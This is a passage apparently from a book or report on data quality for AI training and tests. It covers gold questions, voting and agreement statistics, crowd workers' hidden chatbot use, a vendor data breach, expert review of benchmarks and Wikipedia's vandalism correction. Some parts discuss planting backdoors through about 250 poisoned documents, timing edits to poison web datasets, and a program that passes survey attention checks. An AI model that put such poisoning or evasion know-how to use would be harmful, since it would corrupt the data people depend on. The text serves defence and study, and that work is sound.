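The first rule stops almost every guesser but also turns away about a quarter of the workers who are 90% accurate. A test of 20 questions with three mistakes allowed does better on both counts. No pass mark helps against the person who pastes answers from the AI, who passes more often than the honest worker under every rule. A stricter mark widens the gap. When ten out of ten is required, the honest worker passes 35% of the time and the AI user 60%.

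Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A coin-flipper who can keep opening new accounts has an even chance of passing the nine-out-of-ten test within about 65 tries. A team of 800 guessers would produce eight or nine passes on the first attempt. This is one reason identity checks matter, even though they don't measure the quality of anyone's work.

Ten questions are also too few to measure accuracy well. If a worker gets nine right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 56% to over 99%. More gold questions narrow the range, but if one task in ten is gold, a tenth of the labelling budget is spent on answers the developer already had. Gold questions also become less useful when they are reused. Litman found online groups in which people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, and answers to gold questions that a labelling project keeps reusing will probably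 circulate in the same way.

### Several labels for each item

Where nobody has an answer key, a developer can give the same item to several people and take the majority's answer. If three people each label a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when exactly two or all three are right:

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

If each person is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer of three people lowers the error rate to 10.4%, for three times the labour. With five people it falls to 5.8%, for five times the labour.

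On paper, a crowd can therefore match an expert for less money. For a five-minute judgement, five people at $14 an hour cost $5.83 in total, while one expert at $90 an hour costs $7.50. If the expert is right 95% of the time, the results are almost equally good. But specialist questions are often hard for everyone in the crowd in the same way. If each of three people has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

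Copying also undermines the calculation. If all the labellers paste from one AI model that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time, no matter how many labellers there are. If only two out of three copy the same model, they still always outvote the third. If two out of five do, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, so the developer pays for five labels and gets the accuracy of three independent ones.

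### What agreement can and cannot measure

Agreement statistics measure how consistently people label the same items. The simple percentage of matching labels is misleading, because two people who guess will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each sort the same 100 answers into safe and unsafe and agree on 90 of them. If each reviewer calls 50 answers safe, they would agree by chance half the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.80. If each calls 90 answers safe, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and kappa drops to 0.44. In this second case, the reviewers disagree on 10 of the 15 answers that at least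 one of them called unsafe.

Kappa doesn't measure whether labels are correct. Two honest people who are each right 80% of the time on evenly balanced yes-or-no questions agree on 68% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.36. Two people who copy from the same 80%-accurate model have a kappa of 1. A manager who rewards agreement would promote the copiers and retrain the honest pair, though all four are equally accurate.

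Agreement can also be low because, for example, people read an instruction in two different ways, so someone should look at the disputed items before blaming the workers.

### Estimating workers and answers together

A simple majority gives a careful worker and a careless one the same vote. A developer who knew each worker's accuracy could weight the votes, and one who knew the right answers could measure the accuracy, but at the start of a project both are usually unknown. Dawid and Skene published a way out in 1979, with an example in which several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients. The method works in rounds:

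1. Take a first guess at each item's true label, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each worker gives each answer for each kind of item. This shows, for instance, whether someone passes too many unsafe answers or rejects too many safe ones.
3. Use those rates, and how common each label is, to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
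4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is j is proportional to

P(j) × the product, over its workers, of P(worker's answer | true label is j)

Suppose yes and no are equally common, and the method has estimated one worker's accuracy at 95% and two others' at 60%. If the accurate worker says yes and the other two say no, the odds in favour of yes are (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)², or about 8.4 to 1. The method therefore gives yes a probability of 89%, even though most of the workers said no. It can also use the answers of a worker who has misunderstood the task and reliably gives the opposite answer, since that worker's no counts as evidence for yes.

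The calculation needs workers to label some of the same items, and it assumes that their mistakes are independent given the true label. Copying breaks that assumption. Suppose three of five workers paste answers from the same 80%-accurate model, and the other two are honest and also 80% accurate. The three copiers always form the majority, so after the first round they appear to be 100% accurate. The honest workers appear to be only 68% accurate, because that is how often they match the model. Further rounds won't correct this, because the copiers' high scores reinforce the first estimate. A developer who then removed the lowest-scoring workers would remove the two who answered independently.

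A few gold questions can expose the mistake by showing that the copiers are right only 80% of the time. It therefore makes sense to hold the known answers fixed and let the method estimate the rest.

### Community Alignment and the removal of contributors

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, collected preferences, which have no correct answers. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India saw four responses to each prompt and picked the one they liked best. The dataset holds 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, the team had found that the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences, so they wanted the dataset to capture disagreement. Removing annotators who often differed from the majority, or treating their choices as errors as Dawid and Skene did, would have discarded that disagreement.

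The team therefore tested whether annotators were paying attention. Every annotator first completed ten training tasks, each a multi-turn conversation. In this phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, in which only one response fits the prompt. In one example, the prompt is a request for an essay for a school science project, and the three wrong responses are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two or more attention tests.

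A rule that removes anyone who misses two or more of 20 questions suits easy questions. An attentive person who misses 1% of such questions has less than a 2% chance of being removed. If the questions were hard enough that good workers missed 10% of them, the rule would remove 61% of good workers.

Annotators worked in queues of 500 people from one country and language. A queue could start on the real data only after its members had passed at least 85% of their attention tests. Someone who clicks at random passes a four-way test a quarter of the time, so a queue could just reach 85% with one in five people clicking at random if nobody else made a mistake. The two-failure rule was therefore needed to catch individuals, though the queue rule would catch a group that had misunderstood the instructions.

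The team also asked annotators to explain their choices. Auditors read a random sample of more than 1,000 training conversations, and a queue could advance only if at least 85% of its explanations were medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators explained 28% of their choices, and the team removed those who kept giving poor explanations, pasted in their feedback, or seemed to be using AI to write. In all, it removed more than 350 people.

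These checks also affected who could take part. The auditors needed explanations in English, so every annotator had to know some English, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the results may not represent people who don't speak it. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. A project that wants a wide range of contributors has to budget for that kind of support, or its quality checks will favour young and well-educated people.

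After removing a contributor, the developer still has to decide what to do with the items that person has already delivered. Discarding them all is safest when the person was inventing answers. If the problem appeared only after months of good work, relabelling a sample from each month can show when it began, so that the developer can keep the earlier items.

### Undisclosed use of AI

When a contributor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer has paid for a person's judgement but received a model's output, even though the answers may well be correct. If several contributors use the same model, its errors also look like a consensus among them.

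Researchers noticed crowd workers using language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise ChatGPT's prose to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

The share of survey answers written with AI help varies greatly with where participants are recruited. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a series of surveys with 250 participants in all, in which that share ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The participants were split among several conditions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but small samples are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Asking people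 not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. Perhaps some people who would have pasted an answer wrote a careless one instead.

Most researchers who notice AI use identify it by writing style. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes a survey of researchers who collect data through crowdsourcing. Of the 44 who had observed AI use, 63.6% cited an AI-like writing style as a sign of it. Another 31.8% cited close similarities between different workers' answers, which are more useful evidence because they point directly to a loss of independence. Only five of the 44 used automated detectors. Scale's supervisors had also tried a detector. Landymore reports that they were advised to screen Bulba entries with a tool called ZeroGPT.

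An AI detector's value depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written answers and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are AI-written, it flags 80 of those and 90 human ones, so most of its flags are wrong. If 800 are AI-written, it flags 640 of those and only 20 human ones. The same tool could therefore reasonably support removals on a platform like Mechanical Turk but would be unfair on one like Prolific. Xu and Malkin recommend keystroke records, which give more direct evidence because a long answer that appears all at once probably came from somewhere else, although a contributor can still retype a chatbot's answer by hand. They also recommend instructions and questions written to catch an AI.

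Programs that complete whole surveys without a person are a separate concern. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are easy for a machine but hard for most people, so a correct answer indicates a machine. Such a program would probably pass the Community Alignment test with the science essay easily.

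Westwood showed what a program can do, but not how often people use one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI poses potential challenges for survey research but argue that Westwood's article and two later ones overstate the case and conflate distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood rejected their reply. One co-author of the reply works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study with similar ties to Prolific that found little sign of chatbots so far. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher who called that analysis rigorous, thinks the broader challenge is coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models. Xu and Malkin, who don't work for Prolific, found no participants using AI agents that operate a web browser.

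For now, people pasting in AI output are a better-documented problem than programs working alone. Tick-box labelling is the hardest work to check because it leaves no prose to examine. Developers can rely only on timing, gold questions and suspiciously similar patterns of mistakes. The mistakes are the most telling, because independent workers may agree on an easy question simply by being right, but five people who repeatedly choose the same unusual wrong answer probably have a common source.

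### What a vendor can lose

A vendor that vets people thoroughly collects sensitive records about them and also holds its clients' instructions. In March 2026, an attack on widely used software put both at risk at Mercor. The hacking group TeamPCP obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI services. The group then published two versions of the tool that stole passwords and access keys from any system that installed them. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the release to 27 March and reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM gives the date as 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

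Accounts differ on how much the intruders took. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have obtained as much as four terabytes. The Next Web, relying on court filings and the hackers' claims, describes the stolen data as source code, a user database, video interviews and identity documents. In its account of the completed investigation, Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts and that the impact on customers' information was very limited.

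By 23 April, contractors and others had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. If the plaintiffs are right, much of the leaked data came from vetting contractors, since companies keep recordings and screenshots to check who is working and how.

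Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, which may have revealed how Mercor's clients select data and instruct labellers. That information would interest competitors and help anyone trying to write bad items that pass vetting. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach. Mercor had said in June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Either way, Mercor was soon in talks to raise money at twice its previous valuation, so fear of losing customers may not be enough to make vendors careful.

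None of these reports describes altered training data, and Mercor's account doesn't address the question, so it isn't known whether the leak also involved poisoning. Stolen credentials can sometimes let an intruder change files as well as read them, so a client would need to ask the vendor specifically whether anyone had changed the data.

The labelling instructions need the same protection as the labels. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that a Business Insider investigation found 85 Scale documents, totalling thousands of pages, open to anyone with the link. They included confidential manuals for work on Google's Bard, and outsiders could edit some of the files. An outsider who rewrote one rule in such a manual could lead every honest contributor to make the same mistake. The labellers would agree with one another, and any gold questions based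 on the altered rule would count the wrong answers as correct.

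## Review by experts before acceptance

Even well-chosen contributors make mistakes, so a project still has to decide whether to accept each item they send in. Expert review takes so much of the reviewers' time that it suits only collections small enough for people to read, such as test questions, translations and specialised fine-tuning sets.

### The steps of a gate

A complete gate has seven steps, though few projects carry out all of them.

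1. The contributor submits the item on a form, together with its source and the reasoning behind it.
2. Software rejects anything that is empty, too short, duplicated or in the wrong script.
3. A peer, who does the same kind of work as the author, reads the item for obvious mistakes.
4. An expert reviews it blind, without knowing who wrote it or what other reviewers thought.
5. If reviewers disagree, an adjudicator or a voting rule decides.
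6. The project accepts the item, returns it for revision or rejects it, and records the decision.
7. Later, people who took no part in the review check a sample of the accepted items.

The form can make the expert's work much easier. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) built a test of bioengineering knowledge from questions contributed by 22 research groups. They asked contributors of multiple-choice questions to explain why the correct option was right and each of the others wrong, so a reviewer could look for a faulty step in the argument. However, a reviewer who reads a confident explanation first may just follow it, so it is safer to work out an answer before reading the explanation.

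Voting rules need some care too. When reviewers from several groups re-examined 40 of the BioEVAL questions, a verdict required at least three votes and a two-thirds majority. Reviewers could abstain on questions outside their field, and Ye and colleagues counted a blank as no vote. If the panel was split, the question went back for revision. A question with fewer than three votes and no objection stayed in, so a question could pass even if hardly anyone felt qualified to judge it.

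Sometimes the available reviewers can't tell whether an item is right. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for AI models, and classed 689 as "uncertain". Each of these has a label giving the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. If a project allows only acceptance or rejection, reviewers have to guess about such items, and the project's records won't show which decisions were guesses.

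### How many approvals to require

Suppose contributors submit 10,000 items, of which 20% are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong items while rejecting 5% of the good ones. After one review, the project has accepted 400 wrong items and 7,600 good ones, so 5% of the accepted items are still wrong. If every item needs approval from two reviewers who judge independently, 80 wrong items and 7,220 good ones get through. The residual error rate falls to 1.1%, but the project loses almost 10% of the good items. With k required approvals, the general formula is

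residual error rate = w·mᵏ / (w·mᵏ + (1 − w)·(1 − f)ᵏ)

where w is the share of submissions that are wrong, m is the chance that a reviewer misses a wrong item, and f is the chance that a reviewer rejects a good one.

The table also includes a majority vote, in which a third reviewer reads an item only if the first two disagree. The last column drops the assumption that reviewers err independently and shows the results if half of the 400 wrong items that get past one reviewer would get past any reviewer.

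| Rule | Reviews needed | Good items lost | Residual error rate | Residual error rate if half of the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval | 10,000 | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Two approvals | 18,000 | 9.8% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Three approvals | 25,300 | 14.3% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Two votes out of three | about 21,400 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% |

A third approval looks worthwhile if reviewers err independently. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second approval removes fewer than half of the remaining errors and the third removes almost none, although each one still causes the project to lose good items. The majority vote suits a collection whose good items are hard to replace, such as examples in a language with few writers.

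The number of reviews matters as much as the error rate. At 15 minutes each, the 18,000 reviews needed to get two approvals per item take 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Most projects that collect hundreds of thousands of items therefore look for a way to have experts review only part of the material.

### Thiomi: peers read everything, experts a tenth

*The Thiomi Dataset* (Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues, 2026) describes one such arrangement for text and speech in ten African languages. More than 100 contributors used a website designed for phones. In one part of the project they translated English sentences, and in the other they recorded speech for others to transcribe.

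Software first checks that a sentence isn't empty or too short and that it uses valid characters. At least one other contributor from the same language community then reads it for fluency, accuracy and suitability, and can send it back for up to two rounds of revision. A linguist or language expert reviews a random 10% of the sentences that peers have approved, checking word forms, register, cultural nuance and spelling. The other 90% enter the dataset without expert review.

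The experts read a random sample, so their pass rate also applies approximately to the sentences they didn't read. The last column of the table uses that rate to estimate how many of those sentences an expert would have failed.

| Language | Sentences approved by peers | Expert pass rate | Estimated failures among unread sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 103,086 | 99.7% | 300 |
| Luo | 101,367 | 93.4% | 6,000 |
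| Kimeru | 94,933 | 90.1% | 8,500 |
| Kikuyu | 102,294 | 87.7% | 11,300 |
| Fulani | 64,567 | 79.3% | 12,000 |
| Kamba | 89,504 | 75.2% | 20,000 |

The estimates total about 58,000 sentences, roughly a tenth of the approved text in these languages. Mutisya and colleagues put the text quality at 95% to 98% but do not explain how they measured it. The experts' pass rates are lower, averaging about 88% when weighted by the number of sentences. The two figures may measure different things, because an expert can fail an accurate translation for its spelling or tone. Fulani, for instance, has several competing spelling conventions.

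The peers' approval rates were a poor predictor of what the experts would find. Peers approved every Somali sentence and 98.7% of the Kikuyu ones, but experts then failed 0.3% of the Somali sentences and 12.3% of the Kikuyu ones. Peers also agreed closely with each other, with a kappa above 0.82 in every language, including Kamba, where experts failed a quarter of the sentences peers had approved. Perhaps native speakers share informal habits of spelling and grammar that a linguist would correct.

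A 10% sample is larger than necessary for measuring quality. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, and 1,000 sentences are enough to estimate a pass rate to within about three percentage points. Experts read about 55,600 sentences in the six languages. If they had read 1,000 in each language and the project had used the remaining reviews for Kamba, they would have found about 13,000 faulty sentences instead of 6,500. A Somali linguist can't review Kamba, so the project would have had to move the money and find more Kamba experts.

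For recordings, the project took the opposite approach and had three people listen to every clip. This was practical because most clips last only a few seconds and ordinary contributors can hear background noise, the most common reason for rejection, without special training.

### What a sample can and cannot catch

Sampling works differently against hostile items, because a project needs to find nearly all of them. In the pretraining experiment described earlier, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. If a reviewer reads a random 10% of a collection containing that many, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9²⁵⁰, which is less than one in 200 billion. But the reviewer will see only about 25, and the other 225 will stay in the collection. The audit can therefore reveal an attack, but to remove the remaining documents, the project has to follow up on what the reviewer found, for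 example by reading everything else from the same account.

The alarm also depends on the reviewer recognising a hostile document. If r is the chance of recognising one on sight, the chance that a 10% audit raises the alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.1·r)²⁵⁰

A reviewer who recognises one in ten of the attacker's documents still raises the alarm 92% of the time. If the attacker disguises them so well that the reviewer recognises only one in a hundred, the figure drops to 22%. Giving reviewers a better idea of what to look for helps more than having them read more of the collection.

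A 10% audit is also practical only for fairly small collections. Reviewers would have to read 10,000 examples from a fine-tuning set of 100,000, but about 26 million documents from the largest pretraining set in that experiment, assuming 1,000 tokens per document.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. A reviewer who checks 300 random items and finds no faults can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the collection is faulty, but a collection of 100,000 items could still contain 250 hostile ones.

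### Nupedia, Citizendium and Scholarpedia

Expert review can also fail by accepting too little. The encyclopedia Nupedia opened in March 2000 with a seven-step process. An editor assigned the topic and found a lead reviewer, and the article then went through the lead reviewer's assessment, an open review, two rounds of copyediting and final approval. Nupedia had 21 articles after its first year, while Wikipedia, which anyone could edit, had about 3,900 within five months of opening.

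Larry Sanger was Nupedia's editor-in-chief and helped start Wikipedia. In his 2005 memoir, *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia*, he writes that by early winter 2001 Nupedia had approved about 25 articles and had, as he vaguely recalls, over 150 drafts in progress. At that rate, clearing the existing drafts would have taken about ten years. Jimmy Wales, who founded Nupedia, told *Wired* that it had cost more than $250,000 and produced 12 articles in 18 months. Sanger disputes the count and puts it at just over 20. By Sanger's count, each article cost about $12,000 if Wales's figure for the cost is right.

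A series of handovers can produce this result even when each one usually works. If three out of four articles make it through any given step, only 13% make it through all seven. Sanger also blames the complexity. He had assumed that volunteers would work patiently through the system, and later concluded that an encyclopedia needs experts in charge but not such an elaborate process.

In late 2001, Larry Sanger persuaded Nupedia's advisory board to adopt a two-step process, in which an editor would pass a promising article to one reviewer, who would accept or reject it. He believes this would have produced thousands of articles very quickly. It never went into use, because Wikipedia was taking up his time and Bomis, the company that funded both projects, then ran short of money and laid him off. We therefore can't tell from Nupedia's record how much of its failure was due to the original seven-step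 review process and how much to neglect.

Scholarpedia comes closer to testing a simpler review process. Since 2006, it has published articles by invited or elected experts after anonymous peer review, and a curator, usually the author, approves any later changes. Its authors get a citable publication under their own names, and by 2009 they included 16 Nobel laureates. By 2018 the site had about 1,800 articles, an average of around 140 a year. That is far more than Nupedia produced but much less than Sanger had hoped for from a simple process. Growth then almost stopped, with only seven articles added in 2024.

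Sanger tried a looser arrangement with Citizendium, which opened to the public in 2007. Contributors had to use their real names, but they could edit without prior approval, and experts later marked the best articles as approved. In December 2007, only 1% of its articles had been approved. By October 2011 the site had fewer than 100 active members, and in September 2015 only seven people had edited it in the previous month. Contributors didn't have to wait for approval, so waiting can't explain this decline. Volunteers could already join Wikipedia in seconds and write for a far larger audience.

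These histories matter most for material that goes out of date. A software manual needs a reviewer whenever the software changes, while an article on a settled topic may not need one for years. A project that has lost its reviewers will keep distributing the old manual marked as approved.

### What audits of expert-written tests have found

Test questions are useful for measuring how many errors experts miss. Each has a reference answer, which outsiders have a reason to check when they disagree with their model's score.

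GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein, Hou and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. Skilled people from other fields then tried, with unlimited web access and more than 30 minutes per question on average. The specialists got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards, and the outsiders got 34%. This gap suggests that the questions test real expertise. When a specialist disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong, so a disagreement shows that the question needs another look but not which answer is correct.

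For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers first tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate-level training gave the question writers feedback, and then organisers and experts decided which questions to accept. After release, the organisers invited the public to report problems.

Outsiders soon found many errors in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for literature research, audited 321 of its text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of such a tool and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The organisers then checked a health-focused subset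 themselves and found a disagreement rate of 18%, which rose to 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. Part of the difference between the two audits therefore comes from how they counted objections.

More than a year later, physics questions still had errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how AI models reason, closely reviewed 99 questions that required several steps of physical reasoning and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. If those 99 are typical of similar questions, the true error rate is probably between 10% and 25%.

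Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam and passed 668 of them, or 27%, unchanged. They revised 1,143 and left the rest in the uncertain group. Their 19 categories of defect include faulty notation and unnecessary steps in an explanation, and an uncertain question may turn out to be sound, so these figures don't show that 73% of the answers were wrong.

Revision raised the scores of eight leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty problem statement or answer. However, the team works at Alibaba, including in its Qwen group, which develops models that take this exam, and the reviewers could see whether models' answers matched the key. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' answers swayed them, some of the gain would come from changing the key to agree with the models.

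Mathematics problems can also contain errors, even though a proof can settle an argument. Epoch AI, a research institute, released a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems in June 2026. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of them. These problems are very hard, and few people can check one without a lot of work.

Programming benchmarks can also have errors in the software that grades the answers. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in software and then runs tests on the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the 138 because models often failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones found in the audit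 would mean that at least 16% of the benchmark is flawed. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* rated the benchmark "Flawed".

BioEVAL's audit was similarly selective. The lead researcher in each group had reviewed the group's questions, and a central team had checked them again. After 21 models had taken the test, Ye and colleagues mixed the 20 multiple-choice questions that the fewest models had answered correctly with 20 that every model had answered correctly. Reviewers from other groups examined the 40 questions without knowing which set each came from. They flagged 21 questions, of which 19 needed revision and two had to be removed.

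The published counts also show where the faults were. All 21 models had answered 31 of the original 380 questions correctly, and 26 of those remained after the audit. The reviewers must therefore have flagged five of the 20 easy questions and 16 of the 20 hard ones. Questions that almost every model gets wrong are good candidates for another review, and a project can find them without any expert time. But a project that re-examined only questions that models got wrong would have missed the five easy ones.

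### Why experts miss errors

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. Five minutes is long enough to see whether a question is clear and sounds difficult, but often too short to solve it or search the literature. At $90 an hour, the highest rate in the Community Alignment project, spending five minutes on each of 2,500 questions would cost about $19,000, and spending an hour on each would cost $225,000. Even $225,000 is small compared with the cost of training a large model, but the people who write tests are often not the ones who train the models.

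Incentives can also fill the review queue with bad items. FutureHouse blames the high error rate on the incentives for writing questions that models couldn't answer. Keeping only such questions removes good ones that models can solve, but a question with a wrong answer key usually gets through because correct answers to it are marked wrong.

Suppose authors write 10,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong key, and a filter removes every question where the models' answer matches the key. If models solve 90% of the 9,500 sound questions, 950 survive. If models match the wrong key 10% of the time, 450 of the 500 faulty questions survive too. The error rate rises from 5% to 32% before any expert reviews the questions. A reviewer with the accuracy assumed earlier would bring it down to about 9%. As models improve, the filter removes more of the sound questions and still leaves almost all of the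 faulty ones, so a review that was adequate for one year's test may be too weak for the next.

GPQA designed its payments to counter this problem. Question writers earned bonuses when outsiders failed a question and also when other specialists answered it correctly, so a wrong answer key was likely to cost the writer money.

Payment can also influence reviewers. Thiomi pays contributors for each validated contribution, and peers do most of the validating. In a small language community, a strict reviewer may be withholding money from someone they know. Mutisya and colleagues don't examine whether this affected approvals, but it could be one reason for the gap between peers and experts. Paying reviewers the same amount whatever they decide and hiding contributors' names from them reduce this pressure.

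Mistakes that reviewers share with the author are harder to deal with. An author's colleagues have often read the same papers and use the same methods, so they may make the same mistakes. In BioEVAL, only a few groups wrote the questions in each subfield. The reviewers for the later audit also came from the participating groups and may have known who wrote which questions. Someone from a different laboratory who solves the question without seeing the answer key is more likely to make different mistakes, which is what the calculation for two approvals assumes.

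A project can test its reviewers by planting items with known faults in their queue, as labelling projects do with gold questions. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted faults should resemble the ones that actually reach the queue, including plausible answers with a mistake deep in the reasoning, because a reviewer who catches every misspelling may still miss most mistakes of that kind.

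## Open editing and correction after publication

Open editing avoids the queue that held back Nupedia, but it depends on how quickly someone corrects each mistake. Corrections on Wikipedia often take only a few minutes, which is quick enough for most readers. That can still be too slow if someone copies a training set during those minutes, or if an agent acts on a manual immediately after reading it.

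### How Wikipedia finds bad edits

Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can revert a bad change by restoring the version before it. Reverting usually takes less effort than the vandalism did. Noticing a bad change is harder. Some volunteers patrol a page that lists the latest changes across the site. Others keep a watchlist of articles they care about and look at each change to them. Ordinary readers catch some of the bad changes that these volunteers miss.

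Programs do much of the routine work of checking edits. Edit filters check each change for patterns typical of vandalism. ClueBot NG, which two volunteers created in 2010, uses machine learning to detect vandalism and reverts it automatically. Edit-scoring models, such as those in the ORES service launched in 2015, help patrollers choose which edits to review first, but the patrollers decide whether to revert them.

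Suppose 50 of 1,000 edits are damaging, and 45 of those are among the 100 edits that a model scores as most suspicious. A patroller who reads those 100 finds 45 damaging edits, compared with about five in a random hundred. The other five are scattered among the remaining 900 edits, or one in every 180. In practice, patrollers leave these for readers and for editors who have the page on their watchlists. The model is more likely to miss a calm, well-written falsehood than an insult.

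A bot that reverts edits automatically needs a stricter threshold than a model that only sorts them for patrollers to review. A wrong revert may make a newcomer give up on the site, whereas a patroller can dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds.

Administrators can also restrict who edits a page. Only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits can change a semi-protected article. The next level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and only administrators can edit a fully protected page. These restrictions work well against a sudden crowd. In 2006 the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged his viewers to vandalise the article on elephants, and administrators protected many elephant-related pages. Protection is much less effective against one patient person, who can meet the lower requirements with a few harmless edits.

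Pending changes is the closest Wikipedia comes to vetting edits before publication. On an article with this setting, readers who aren't logged in see the last accepted version until an experienced editor approves the new one. Jimmy Wales pressed for such a system in January 2009, after vandals edited the articles on US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that they had died. English Wikipedia has used it on selected articles, especially those about living people. Reviewers mainly look for vandalism and sometimes for a source, so their approval means much less than an expert's.

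### How long bad edits last

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reports how fast editors reverted changes on English Wikipedia between January 2021 and June 2022. The team recognised reverts by stock phrases in editors' comments and assumed that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. Editors made about half of the reverts within five minutes, 68% within an hour and 90% within a day.

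Carlini and colleagues put the average time to revert vandalism at 2.5 hours, which is probably too low. If a tenth of reverts take more than 24 hours, they alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average, and the 22% that take between an hour and a day push it past 2.5. The team also acknowledges that its method understates the delay when the vandalism is older than the last edit. The measurement covers only edits that someone eventually reverted, so it leaves out hoaxes that nobody has noticed.

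Wikipedia corrects damaging edits quickly in large part because of bots. One of them, ClueBot NG, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a stretch. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns as a natural experiment and found that people still corrected the encyclopedia, but damaging edits took almost twice as long to revert. A project that copies Wikipedia's open editing without its bots will probably correct errors more slowly than Wikipedia does.

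The worst hoaxes on Wikipedia last for years. In May 2005, an unregistered user in Australia created an unsourced two-sentence article about Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Aboriginal god, and it survived for almost ten years. The name was probably "Jared Owens" with different spacing and punctuation. In February 2012, British students edited the article on the electric toaster to credit its invention to a man called Alan MacMasters. One of them later created an article about MacMasters, and several newspapers cited it before someone exposed the hoax in July 2022. Such citations make a hoax harder to remove, because an editor who checks the claim will find newspapers that seem to confirm it.

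On Chinese Wikipedia, an editor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 articles about invented episodes in medieval Russian history between 2012 and 2022. She posed as a scholar and used extra accounts. Few Chinese readers could check the Russian sources, and the articles supported one another. Patrollers who look for insults or deleted paragraphs have little reason to question a detailed article about a medieval silver mine.

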